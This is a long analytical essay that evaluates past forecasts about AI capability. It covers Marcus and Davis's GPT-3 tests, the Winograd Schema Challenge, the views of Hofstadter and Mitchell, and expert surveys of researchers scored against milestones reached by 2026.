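The full results were less one-sided than the article. Marcus and Davis listed all 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They had designed the prompts to be hard and thrown out any that a game running on a version of GPT-3 answered sensibly. They therefore called the totals "essentially meaningless". The tests could show that GPT-3 made silly mistakes but not how often it made them.

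Other people soon tried the prompts on newer models. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander gave an improved version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and judged that it got five to seven right. He also gave it six that the original GPT-3 had failed, and scored its answers 4.5 out of 6. In 2023 the LessWrong post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 answered all 15 correctly.

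| Start of the story | 2020 answer | Improved GPT-3, 2022 | GPT-4, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You drink cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it | You die | You take a sip to see how it tastes | Correct |
| A dining table is too wide for the door | Saw the door in half | Take the legs off the table | Correct |
| A lawyer's suit is dirty but a stylish bathing suit is clean | Wear it to court | Wear it and apologize | Correct |
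| Your clothes are at the dry cleaner's; where are they? | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's | Correct |
| Jack already has a top | "I will get Jack a top" | "He will like a bottom" | Correct |

Marcus and Davis objected that Alexander had retested only prompts that the older models failed, so he could find improvement but not deterioration. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), they reran 80 prompts on the improved model and found that it succeeded on 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. The answers were less bizarre, but some had got worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log if there were six, two leave and three join, the 2020 model had correctly answered seven, but the newer one answered five.

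Their objection was fair, but the rerun was too small to show that progress had been slight. Even if we treat every test as independent, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is about seven percentage points:

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 80 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 157) ≈ 0.07

A measured gain of five points is therefore compatible with a true gain of zero or of well over ten. The grading was also strict. One answer sensibly suggested asking the waiter for a spoon for the soup, but it counted as a failure because it mentioned a fork as an alternative.

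Another worry was that OpenAI had trained its models on the critics' own examples. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, raised this possibility after GPT-3 began giving the same sensible answer every time to a question it had once answered with nonsense. OpenAI kept its training data secret, so outsiders couldn't rule this out. Alexander had tried similar questions with different details and found no sign of cheating. Someone who reworded a couple of the prompts for GPT-4 said it did just as well.

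Another reader pointed out that web pages mocking GPT-3's mistakes mostly reprint the wrong answers. A model that only cut and pasted would have learned to repeat them. Memorized answers are very unlikely to explain most of the improvement, given how general-purpose models have performed since.

### What a silly mistake proves

People also drew different conclusions from the same results, because a model's answer often depended on how they asked. The LessWrong post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* reported that GPT-3 did well on questions Marcus had posed to GPT-2 when the prompt introduced them as questions to the physicist Stephen Hawking. Marcus and Davis similarly found that GPT-3 gave the right answer about grape juice when they presented the story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures.

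Alexander thought poor phrasing explained many of the failures. Marcus and Davis replied that users can't know in advance which phrasing will work. Both points are correct, but they support different forecasts. A model's success under even one phrasing is good evidence about future capability, because the next version will probably answer the same question under more phrasings. Someone who wants to use the current model for medical advice should care more about the failures.

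Alexander saw a pattern in these disputes. A company releases a model, and Marcus finds simple tasks that it fails and says they require real intelligence. A bigger model then does the tasks, and critics find new ones. Alexander was in effect discounting claims about what AI couldn't do, as others discount hype, because earlier claims of that kind had failed. He had few past cases to go on, but they gave better forecasts about particular mistakes than Marcus's theory did.

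In *What does it mean when an AI fails* (2022), Marcus denied that he had moved the goalposts since *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with Davis, and said that companies had fixed some of his examples without fixing the general problems. One LessWrong commenter defended looking for new failures, on the grounds that nobody has an exact definition of human intelligence to test against. The commenter argued that as long as people keep finding important abilities that a model lacks, it is reasonable to say that it isn't yet generally intelligent. Another replied that if some class of problems will stay hard, somebody should be able to build a test from it that models keep failing year after year. The second commenter's standard is more useful for judging forecasts, because it commits the critic to a test in advance.

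Marcus offered to bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, they would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he agreed with the prediction. He was claiming only that later versions would fix particular problems, and he doubted that Marcus wanted to argue otherwise.

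### The wall and the symbols

Marcus's most famous forecast is the title of his 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. It opens with Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists and turns to scaling, which means improving models by making them larger and giving them more data. Marcus pointed out that the scaling laws were only observed trends, which might not continue, and that they measured how well a model predicts words, not whether it understands them. He cited research in which larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy, and wrote that the field might already be approaching diminishing returns.

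He again recommended combining deep learning with symbols. His best new evidence was a 2021 contest in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time. A program built entirely on symbols beat the best deep learning entry by three to one.

GPT-4 appeared a year after the essay. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus (2024) graded the essay himself and marked nearly everything in it "still true". He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" but said the essay had been about obstacles to general intelligence. Many of the statements he graded, such as that AI has often been overhyped, were descriptions that were unlikely to become false in two years. He said he would soften the essay's title slightly. As a forecast, that title was badly wrong, because a reader who took it literally in 2022 would have expected little of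 the progress that followed.

Marcus has a better case on symbols. In 2024 he pointed to systems that look up documents before answering, and to AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind program that combines a language model with a symbolic one to solve geometry problems. Models now run ordinary code as they work, and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis depended on Lean, a symbolic tool, to check it. Someone who took Marcus's advice in 2018 and worked on hybrids would have been doing valuable work.

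But in 2018 Marcus expected a different division of work, with deep learning mostly handling perception, such as recognizing objects and syllables, and symbols playing a vital role in abstract reasoning. In current systems the neural network does much of the reasoning, selects which tools to use and often writes the code. In a March 2026 discussion on frontpage, a site that mirrors the forum Hacker News, a former admirer of Marcus argued that today's agents were exactly the hybrids Marcus had wanted. The commenter suggested that Marcus might be reluctant to say so because a language model still does the reasoning at their core.

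### Grading 2,218 claims

The largest attempt to score Marcus's later writing is Dave Goldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (2026), which covers 474 posts that Marcus had published on his Substack newsletter since May 2022. Goldblatt used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims and grade them against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. Each claim has a date, a target, a type such as descriptive or causal, and a verdict such as "supported" or "contradicted".

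Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked, but his accuracy varied a lot by subject. He did best on specific technical flaws. Of his 120 claims about hallucination (false statements a model presents as fact), 57% were supported, while 41% of his 63 claims that AI was a financial bubble were contradicted. Goldblatt wrote in the frontpage discussion that the evidence was strongest against the claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, and that Marcus made them more often as the contradictory evidence grew.

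These percentages deserve little weight. No person checked the verdicts, and Goldblatt conceded that using language models to grade claims about language models was circular. Claude produced the main figures without recording reasons or sources. ChatGPT grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared them with AI companies' own documents, but companies seldom publish confirmation of their critics' complaints.

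The choice of claims is a bigger problem. One "supported" claim was that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Giving it the same weight as a claim about the future of deep learning makes the overall score almost meaningless. Kurzweil's scores had the same problem.

Marcus's bubble claims may also need regrading, because on November 5, 2026, he wrote that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped". A crash would not show that the technology had stopped improving, since railways and the internet both survived financial crashes.

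### Naming a flaw and expecting it to last

Nine of the ten headings in the 2018 paper contain the words "thus far". Read literally, they describe deep learning in January 2018, and most were accurate. They became forecasts only when readers assumed the flaws would last, or when Marcus said that fixing them would take "entirely different sorts of tools".

Marcus's 1997 experiment found a real weakness in one kind of network, but he underestimated how much better designs and more data would reduce it. His small networks had to learn to copy each digit separately, so practice on the other digits did not help with the last one. Marcus knew that a different design could solve some problems of this kind, and gave the example of convolution, which lets a network recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture. The Google design behind GPT-3, already public when he wrote his 2018 paper, likewise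 applies the same learned connections at every position in a text. GPT-3 was also trained on a large part of the internet, so far fewer questions fell outside the range of its examples.

Marcus was much better at predicting that models would stay unreliable. In 2022 he said he would be "very surprised" if GPT-4 were reliable, though he thought it might take three paragraphs rather than one to break it. GPT-4 did keep making mistakes, and the 2026 figures on guessing show that several of the best models still do. His 2012 and 2018 critiques were therefore a good guide for deciding whether to let an AI system work unsupervised, but they did poorly at predicting what it would be able to do.

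The psychologist Steven Pinker, who had taught Marcus, made a clearer forecast. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples avoid the blunders of earlier ones?*, he doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the mistakes Marcus and Davis had found in the one before. GPT-4's 15 correct answers are evidence against that forecast. But Pinker added that avoiding those mistakes would not show that larger models were approaching general intelligence.

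Marcus left himself a similar way out. In 2022 he wrote that large language models "on their own" are inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world, and that he could retire if that ever changed. This claim is getting harder to test because companies now usually sell their models together with search engines, calculators and programs that run code.

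## Hofstadter, Mitchell and the claim that machines could not handle meaning

In the summer of 2010, a decade before he and Marcus tested GPT-3, Ernest Davis spent an hour a day writing sentences that he expected to defeat any program without common sense. Many critics of AI shared his view that a machine had to understand what words mean before it could handle language well, and they thought machines were nowhere near understanding anything. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who won a Pulitzer Prize for his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and his former student Melanie Mitchell both argued this in public, though Hofstadter changed his mind in 2023.

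### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Davis was building a test that Hector Levesque, whom Kruel also interviewed, had proposed that year. The test takes its name from Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis included the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. People who know why a council might refuse a permit understand both versions correctly without noticing the ambiguity, which grammar alone can't resolve.

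*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains how the test's designers tried to keep out programs that only count words. The sentences come in pairs, and a program sees one from each pair, picked at random, and chooses which of two things the pronoun refers to. A simple rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right for one sentence of the pair and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on average. The designers also tried to exclude pairs that word associations could solve, such as one with a racecar zooming by a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. People get about 95% of the sentences right. Levesque thought the test would be easier to mark than Turing's and harder to cheat on.

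Six programs entered the only contest, in 2016. Most relied on stored knowledge that their developers had chosen to fit the published examples, and did no better than chance on new ones. The best entry, which used a neural network, scored 58%. Three years later, programs scored close to the human level.

| Date | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 pronoun problems at the contest | 58% |
| 2018 | The original 285 sentences | 57.1% |
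| May 2019 | The first 273 of those sentences | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | The same 273 sentences | 90.1% |

*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) describes the 2018 score as the first better-than-chance result on the original sentences. The two 2019 systems were language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text and then on pronoun questions like those in the test.

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that passing the test did not show common sense, let alone intelligence. The group included Marcus, as well as Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had both helped develop the test. Some of the test's sentences were easier than they looked. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, and a program can work out what "it" refers to just by associating "roof" with "repaired". Other researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273.

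These easy sentences can't explain the scores. Even if the best 2019 system got all 37 right, it must have got about 89% of the other 236:

(0.901 × 273 − 37) / 236 ≈ 0.89

Two other findings support the designers' conclusion better. When another team changed the training and scoring to remove unintended help, the models scored significantly lower. Models that chose the right meaning also often could not pick the right explanation for it.

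The designers also admitted they had been wrong to assume that, because people use common sense to interpret these sentences, a machine would have to use it too.

Hofstadter had warned Davis about this in a February 2011 email. He predicted that "very smart engineering types" would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence and make no progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues call the email prescient, and Hofstadter was right that the test would be beaten without settling anything about understanding. But he expected narrow tricks, and the method that worked was very general. Apart from the extra practice on pronouns, most of the training was not specific to the test, and larger models of the same kind were soon writing essays and computer programs.

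### Google Translate and the towels

By 2018 Google had rebuilt its translation service with deep learning, and Hofstadter had read that human translators might soon do little more than fix a machine's mistakes. He tested the service and reported the results in an essay for The Atlantic, *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018).

His first test described a house where everything comes in pairs, with his and her cars, towels and libraries. This is hard to translate into French because the words for "his" and "her" agree with the thing owned, not the owner. Google Translate gave "sa voiture et sa voiture", which doesn't show that one car is his and the other hers. Hofstadter then wrote a French version that specified the owners ("sa voiture à elle et sa voiture à lui") and had the program translate it into English. It produced "his own car and his own car" and used "his" for all the towels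 and libraries too.

Hofstadter concluded that the program knew nothing about couples or their towels, and that it didn't even know "that words stand for things". A friend asked whether a database a million or a billion times larger would solve the problem. Hofstadter thought not, because the program was failing for lack of ideas, and more data would not supply them. He believed machines could in principle understand language, but that this was "extremely far away". He promised to bow out when a translation program wrote a witty novel in English verse.

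Hofstadter described the 2018 program's failures accurately, but his forecast about data was poor. Today's language models, which learned from far more text, can easily handle the sentence about the cars and towels. Larger networks and further training also helped, but nobody had to supply the ideas separately.

Hofstadter was unusually frank about his motives in the essay. He wrote that the prospect of machines replacing translators frightened and revolted him, and that he had run his tests partly in the hope of reassurance. He said real machine understanding was far away, then added that this was at least what he "fervently hopes". Skeptics had accused Kurzweil of predicting what he wanted to be true, but wanting progress to be slow can bias a forecast too.

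### What Hofstadter conceded in 2023

Hofstadter changed his mind without waiting for the novel in verse. In June 2023 he told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind, and he had never imagined one surpassing it. Now he thought machines might soon become far more intelligent than people. He partly thought "soon" meant five years, partly thought it meant 20, and partly had no idea.

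He gave the accumulation of results as his reason. Programs had beaten the best players at chess and then at Go. They had become better and better at translation, and then at answering hard questions in ordinary language and even writing poetry. The design of the new models surprised him as well. Signals in them pass through the layers in one direction only, and he would never have expected anything deep to come out of such a network. (Each word a model writes does become part of its input for the next one.)

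Hofstadter also changed his mind about whether machines' words have meaning, based on a theory he had held for decades. In the 1960s he wrote a program that produced random grammatical sentences, and he wondered what his own words had that the program's lacked. He concluded that symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world. By 2023 he thought the words of systems like ChatGPT were doing this "a great deal". He therefore felt he had to grant these systems some meaning, and with it some ideas, some thinking and perhaps some consciousness. He called the view that they only push meaningless symbols around "misleading and misled".

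Hofstadter didn't concede that language models were reliable. He told Kim about ChatGPT's supposed proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false for n = 1. According to The Decoder's *"Gödel, Escher, Bach" author Douglas Hofstadter fears AI* (2023), he also called it "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities about the world.

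The change was also less sudden than it looked. The LessWrong post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk* (2023) says he had been expressing similar fears in private since at least 2014. If so, he already doubted his arguments against the machines when he made them in the 2018 essay, which only hinted at those doubts. The post adds that people had widely cited his criticisms of GPT-2 and GPT-3, while the interview in which he reversed himself seemed to have attracted little notice.

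### Mitchell's certainty

Mitchell published her best-known argument in The New York Times on November 5, 2018, and a journal reprinted it as Mitchell (2019), *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*. The title comes from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning". Mitchell (2020) explains in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* that the phrase refers to the belief that people understand the situations they encounter, while even the best machines do not.

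The article cited two forecasts. Mark Zuckerberg had said in 2015 that Facebook would make AI better than humans at vision, hearing, language and general cognition within five to ten years. Shane Legg had predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Mitchell wrote that she had seen similar predictions fail during her decades in the field and was "certain these latest forecasts will fall short as well."

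Mitchell made the same point in the slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and the Barrier of Meaning*, with a series of old quotations. They include Simon's and Minsky's promises from the 1960s and a 1958 newspaper report that the US Navy expected a new machine, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious. The Navy's hopes were absurdly premature, but the perceptron was an early neural network, and programs descended from it now talk, see and write. Mitchell used the example to discredit new forecasts, many of which came true through later versions of the same method.

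Taken literally, Mitchell's prediction has done fairly well. Zuckerberg's ten years ran out in 2025, when AI was still not better than people at everything he had listed. The mid-2020s are nearly over, and researchers disagree about whether human-level AI exists. But the date she attributed to Legg was a little earlier than the median of 2028 he had given Kruel. If human-level AI arrives around 2028, she will have been right that the deadline would be missed but wrong to say that people "vastly underestimated" the difficulty.

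Mitchell also predicted in the article how progress would come, and this prediction was less accurate. She wrote that getting past the barrier would "likely require a step backward", away from ever bigger networks and data collections and toward the study of human thought. GPT-3 appeared eighteen months later, and the biggest advances since then have come from training larger networks on more data, along with new training methods that owe little to psychology. She also listed "automated scientific discovery" among the things that, in her view, promoters were wrongly describing as about to become mainstream. By 2026 AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics, though automated discovery isn't routine in every science.

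Some of the errors she cited have become rare, but others persist. In 2018 Google Translate rendered a pig's pen as a writing pen (*stylo*), a kind of mistake current models rarely make. Like Marcus, she had also complained that irrelevant text easily fooled question-answering programs. In June 2026, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she cited recent evidence of this problem from researchers at Apple. In 2025 they found that every model they tested did substantially worse on arithmetic problems when they added useless details, such as a remark that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average.

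### How Mitchell puts the question now

In July 2026 an interviewer asked Mitchell what had surprised her most in the past few years. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she said she "never would've dreamed" that AI would come so far just by training on huge amounts of human language and images.

Mitchell no longer talks about a single barrier. When asked what would count as evidence that a machine understands, she replied that the word has many meanings and that a visiting philosopher had once divided it into 25 types. She thinks a system can understand along one dimension and not another. For example, a chatbot can write a beautiful, coherent short story but often fail in strange ways when asked about it. Separate abilities are easier to investigate than the question of 2018, because researchers can measure each one and see whether it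 improves.

Her approach to forecasts has changed less. *Jagged Intelligence* again quotes Simon's failed prediction, this time before a January 2026 remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models might be 6 to 12 months from doing everything software engineers do. She objects that companies test AI on separate tasks, while a job also requires people to connect tasks and adapt to change. This is a better argument than pointing to past failed predictions because it identifies something a model might be unable to do. She also no longer says she is certain, and writes that it is unclear whether anyone is much closer to predicting AI's future accurately.

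### Can a machine pass without understanding?

Many people argue that AI's success on tests does not show understanding. Mitchell illustrates this with Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reading people's faces, since he failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. AI systems have relied on similar cues. One network that classified skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors' pictures of malignant lesions often included one.

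The Clever Hans comparison is a good reason to distrust a high score until somebody has checked for shortcuts, but it is much less convincing as an explanation of everything AI now does. Quanta Magazine discusses an AI system that had recently solved Paul Erdős's problem about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart, by combining two areas of mathematics in a new way. Nobody knew the answer beforehand, so the system could not have picked it up from a questioner as Clever Hans did. Mitchell called the combination creative, though she wanted to know how many wrong paths the system had tried first.

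One can still say that the system solved the problem without understanding it. *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?* (Downes, 2026) discusses interviews in which five experts mostly argued that human and machine intelligence are fundamentally different. One of them, the linguist Emily Bender, said that people attach meaning to words. Downes, who thinks the two are basically the same, complains that the experts never say what makes them different and suspects that they don't know how people attach meaning to words.

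Judging the forecasts does not require settling that dispute. "Machines do not understand" is a claim about what goes on inside them, and it predicts failure at a task only if the task requires understanding. Levesque thought that interpreting pronouns did, and Hofstadter thought the same of good translation. Once machines could do these things, a critic could either credit them with some understanding, as Hofstadter did, or admit that the task had never required it, as the designers of the Winograd test did. On either view, a lack of understanding was a poor reason to expect machines to fail.

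## What machine learning researchers and forecasting crowds expected

Hofstadter, Mitchell and Marcus are known for their views on AI because they argued for them in public, which most researchers never do. In 2016 Katja Grace, who found the error in Armstrong and Sotala's study, surveyed several hundred of the others. Her survey is the best record of what machine learning researchers expected between the ImageNet result and GPT-3, and it contains enough dated forecasts to test the hype discount with numbers.

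### The 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and three colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at either of two leading machine learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, and 352 of them (21%) replied. They left the subject out of the invitation so that people with strong opinions about AI's future would be no more likely than others to answer. Those who answered were similar in seniority and citation counts to those who didn't. The survey is therefore far more representative than the published predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied.

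The main question defined human-level AI very strictly, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition in an earlier survey required only that machines could carry out most professions as well as a typical person. Each respondent gave three dates or three probabilities. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061.

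A smaller group got a different question, about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their answers gave a 50% chance by 2138. A job is made up of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should also be able to do every job, and the second date should be no later than the first. It was 77 years later. The respondents also thought their own job, AI researcher, would take 80 to 124 years to automate, depending on where they had studied, though AI research is surely one of the tasks in "every task". (Views on this have changed a great deal. When Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025, 20 of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.)

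Even small changes in wording changed the answers. Respondents gave a median answer of 40 years away when asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance, but a median of 30% when asked for the chance of human-level AI within 40 years. Grace and her colleagues had no good evidence about which wording produces better forecasts, so they averaged the two.

Researchers' forecasts for human-level AI varied with the region where they had been undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Neither seniority nor citation counts predicted their answers, so asking only the most eminent researchers would not have settled the matter.

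I give the 2061 date little weight, since the answer to a logically similar question differed by most of a century. But the survey shows that typical researchers were much less skeptical than Shermer, who had said "centuries" four years earlier, and much less bullish than Legg.

### Testing the discount on 32 milestones

The survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, from winning at poker to writing a best-selling novel. For each task, some respondents estimated the number of years until it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

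Levermore (2023) scored these answers for the research group Rethink Priorities six and a half years after the survey. He allowed one year for a laboratory to do the work, so he used the researchers' forecasts for the first five and a half years. By his count, AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, and the median forecasts implied about nine.

To calculate a Brier score, Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the survey had asked about. For example, the researchers gave simple Python programming a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, so he treated their forecast for 5.5 years as 10%.

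Levermore published a score of 0.19 on March 1, 2023, and corrected it to 0.21 two days later. Readers had persuaded him that two of his rulings were wrong: AI had not yet beaten the best StarCraft players, and ChatGPT could already explain moves in a game. A copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* on the AI Impacts blog still has the old figure.

The corrected score is easy to check. Six tasks that the researchers had given a 10% chance came true, for a squared gap of 0.81 each. Seven had a 50% chance, which costs 0.25 whatever happens. The other 19 turned out as the researchers expected, at a cost of 0.01 each:

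(6 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.25 + 19 × 0.01) / 32 ≈ 0.21

StarCraft was one of the 50% forecasts, so the whole change came from the ruling on explaining moves.

Levermore then asked how the researchers would have done if they had been more skeptical or more optimistic. He multiplied or divided all their waiting times by 1.2 and by 1.5 and scored the results. The right-hand column below shows each score recalculated from his published table, using the rounding rule he describes and counting anything under 10% as 10%.

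| Version of the forecasts | Levermore's score | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 | 0.25 |

(Levermore gives 0.26 for the first row in his summary and 0.27 in the body of his article.)

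Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5, a simple form of the hype discount, made the forecasts worse, and so did dividing by 1.5. These changes did less harm in the recalculation, but the researchers' original dates still scored best. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so either of the larger shifts would have erased most or all of the researchers' advantage over a person who knew nothing.

The comparison with the more skeptical version is more robust than the comparison with the optimistic one. Levermore judged that AI could not yet write a high school essay that would earn high marks, and several readers disagreed. If we count that task as done, the researchers score 0.24 and the skeptical version 0.27, while the optimistic version stays at 0.25. The 0.01 gap between the researchers and the optimistic version is too small to be meaningful, because there are only 32 tasks and many are closely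 related.

Levermore also shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, which raised the score to 0.31. The researchers therefore seem to have had some idea of which tasks AI would master first.

### The milestones in December 2026

The record looks worse after nearly four more years. The table below uses the median dates that Levermore scored. Alexander graded the outcomes up to 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*, with help from three judges, and I judged the later ones.

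| Milestone | Median date in 2016 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove new theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | Done by 2026 | About 40 years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | Done in 2025 | 26 years early |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2026 | Done in 2021 | 5 years early |
| Transcribe accented speech as well as a person | 2026 | Done in 2022 | 4 years early |
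| Write a high school history essay that earns high marks | 2023 | Done in 2023 | On time |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Done in 2019 | On time |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2021 | Not done by 2023, and no clear result since | Late |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | Not done by 2023, and no clear result since | Late |
| Fold laundry as well as people do | 2021 or 2022 | Not done by 2023; robots now fold clothes, but not clearly as well and as fast | Late |
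| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | No public demonstration that I know of | Due now |

The Putnam is a yearly mathematics exam for North American undergraduates, and the typical score is close to zero. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, compared with 90 for the best student. The machine learning researchers had given this at most a 10% chance of happening before 2031.

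The theorem-proving milestone is harder to judge. It requires a system that routinely proves publishable theorems on its own and also decides which theorems to prove. The survey asked what a leading laboratory could do within a year if it tried, and by that standard I think the milestone has clearly been met. A stricter judge could say that no system has quite done this, because Alpöge guided Claude's approach even in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. The researchers hadn't ruled the milestone out, giving it a 10% chance by 2026.

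Levermore noticed in 2023 that AI had progressed faster than expected at writing text and code and slower at games and robotics. Progress in mathematics has since made the first half of this pattern much stronger. The delays in games are partly due to the big laboratories turning to language models, which left them little reason to return to games such as Angry Birds. Some of those tasks may have been feasible for years, as the survey defines feasibility. Lack of interest is a less plausible explanation for the delays in robotics, since many companies would like to sell a machine that folds laundry.

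A forecaster in 2016 might have anticipated some of this. The roboticist Hans Moravec had pointed out in the 1980s that computers do well on tests of adult reasoning but struggle to see and move as well as a one-year-old. His observation gave a reason to doubt the dates for laundry and Lego, but not those for essays or theorems.

A general discount adjusts every forecast by the same factor. Multiplying the predicted waits by 1.5 moves laundry folding from about 2022 to 2024, which is an improvement, and Lego from 2026 to 2031, which may also prove to be an improvement. But it also moves the Putnam from 2051 to about 2068 and publishable theorems from 2066 to 2091. An optimistic adjustment, dividing every wait by 1.5, would still have put the Putnam in 2039.

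The essay forecast also looks better here than it would have under the other wording. Grace's published figures average the answers to both wordings, which gives a forecast of 2026 for the essay, three years too late. Levermore and Alexander both used only the answers to "by what year?", which tended to be earlier. Their finding that the researchers were about right in the first six years therefore depends partly on that choice.

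### The same questions in 2022

Alexander counted six milestones in the first survey that came later than the median predicted date and six that came earlier, with only one serious miss, Angry Birds. He wrote that he would be in awe of the surveyed researchers if there had been no second survey.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and researchers from the same two conferences, and 738 people answered. Some of the 32 milestones had already been reached, but she kept them so that the two surveys would match. The 2022 respondents expected AI to beat top poker professionals in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had done so in 2019. They expected AI to reach the Python programming milestone in 2025, although it had done so in 2021.

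The researchers may have assumed they had misunderstood a question about something that already existed. Alexander tested this explanation by looking at ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey and, according to his judges, met five more of the milestones. None of these had been met when the researchers answered, so the explanation could not apply to them. Their median forecasts ranged from four to ten years.

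Alexander also reports that AI reached nine milestones earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none later. This result was almost inevitable, because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest median date in the survey was 2024, so no forecast could yet have proved too early. His better evidence is that the respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. The correlation between the order they expected and the order in which things happened was also very weak, at 0.1 to 0.2.

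Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded right for a hard but possible problem, rather than forecasting a date. This could explain why the same kind of people did so well in 2016 and so badly in 2022. Someone who always says "six years" will predict 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the event happens in 2023, the first answer will be off by one year and the second by five.

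He tested this by comparing the two sets of dates. The dates would not have changed if the researchers had been forecasting dates and had learned nothing new, and would have moved six years later if they had been repeating a fixed number of years. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two.

I find this persuasive, and it weakens Levermore's result. The 2016 answers may have been well placed partly because AI happened to reach the middling tasks about when people always predict it will. This doesn't justify the hype discount, though, because moving the 2022 dates later would have made them even less accurate for every milestone that AI has reached since.

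The second survey's forecasts also look better now than when Alexander wrote. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for the Putnam moved from 2051 to 2027, and for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037. The 2022 forecast for the Putnam was two years off. The 2022 respondents were badly informed about what AI could already do, but their forecasts for the hardest intellectual tasks in the survey were far closer than those of the 2016 group.

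Alexander ended by warning readers not to adjust the forecasts for bias. He expected some to say that forecasters fall for hype, so AI must be further off, and others to say that new technology always blindsides forecasters, so AI must be closer. He pointed out that the forecasters he knew had already thought about both biases, so a reader who corrects for them again is replacing hundreds of people's guesses about the likely errors with one guess.

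### How the dates for human-level AI moved

The median for human-level AI hardly changed for six years and then fell sharply.

| Survey | Respondents | Machines better at every task | Every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the first survey, ran a similar one with other colleagues in late 2019 and got a median of 2060. So two surveys taken before GPT-3 and one taken two years after it gave almost the same date. The predicted date for automating every occupation was 26 years later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 one, although AI had become better at writing in between.

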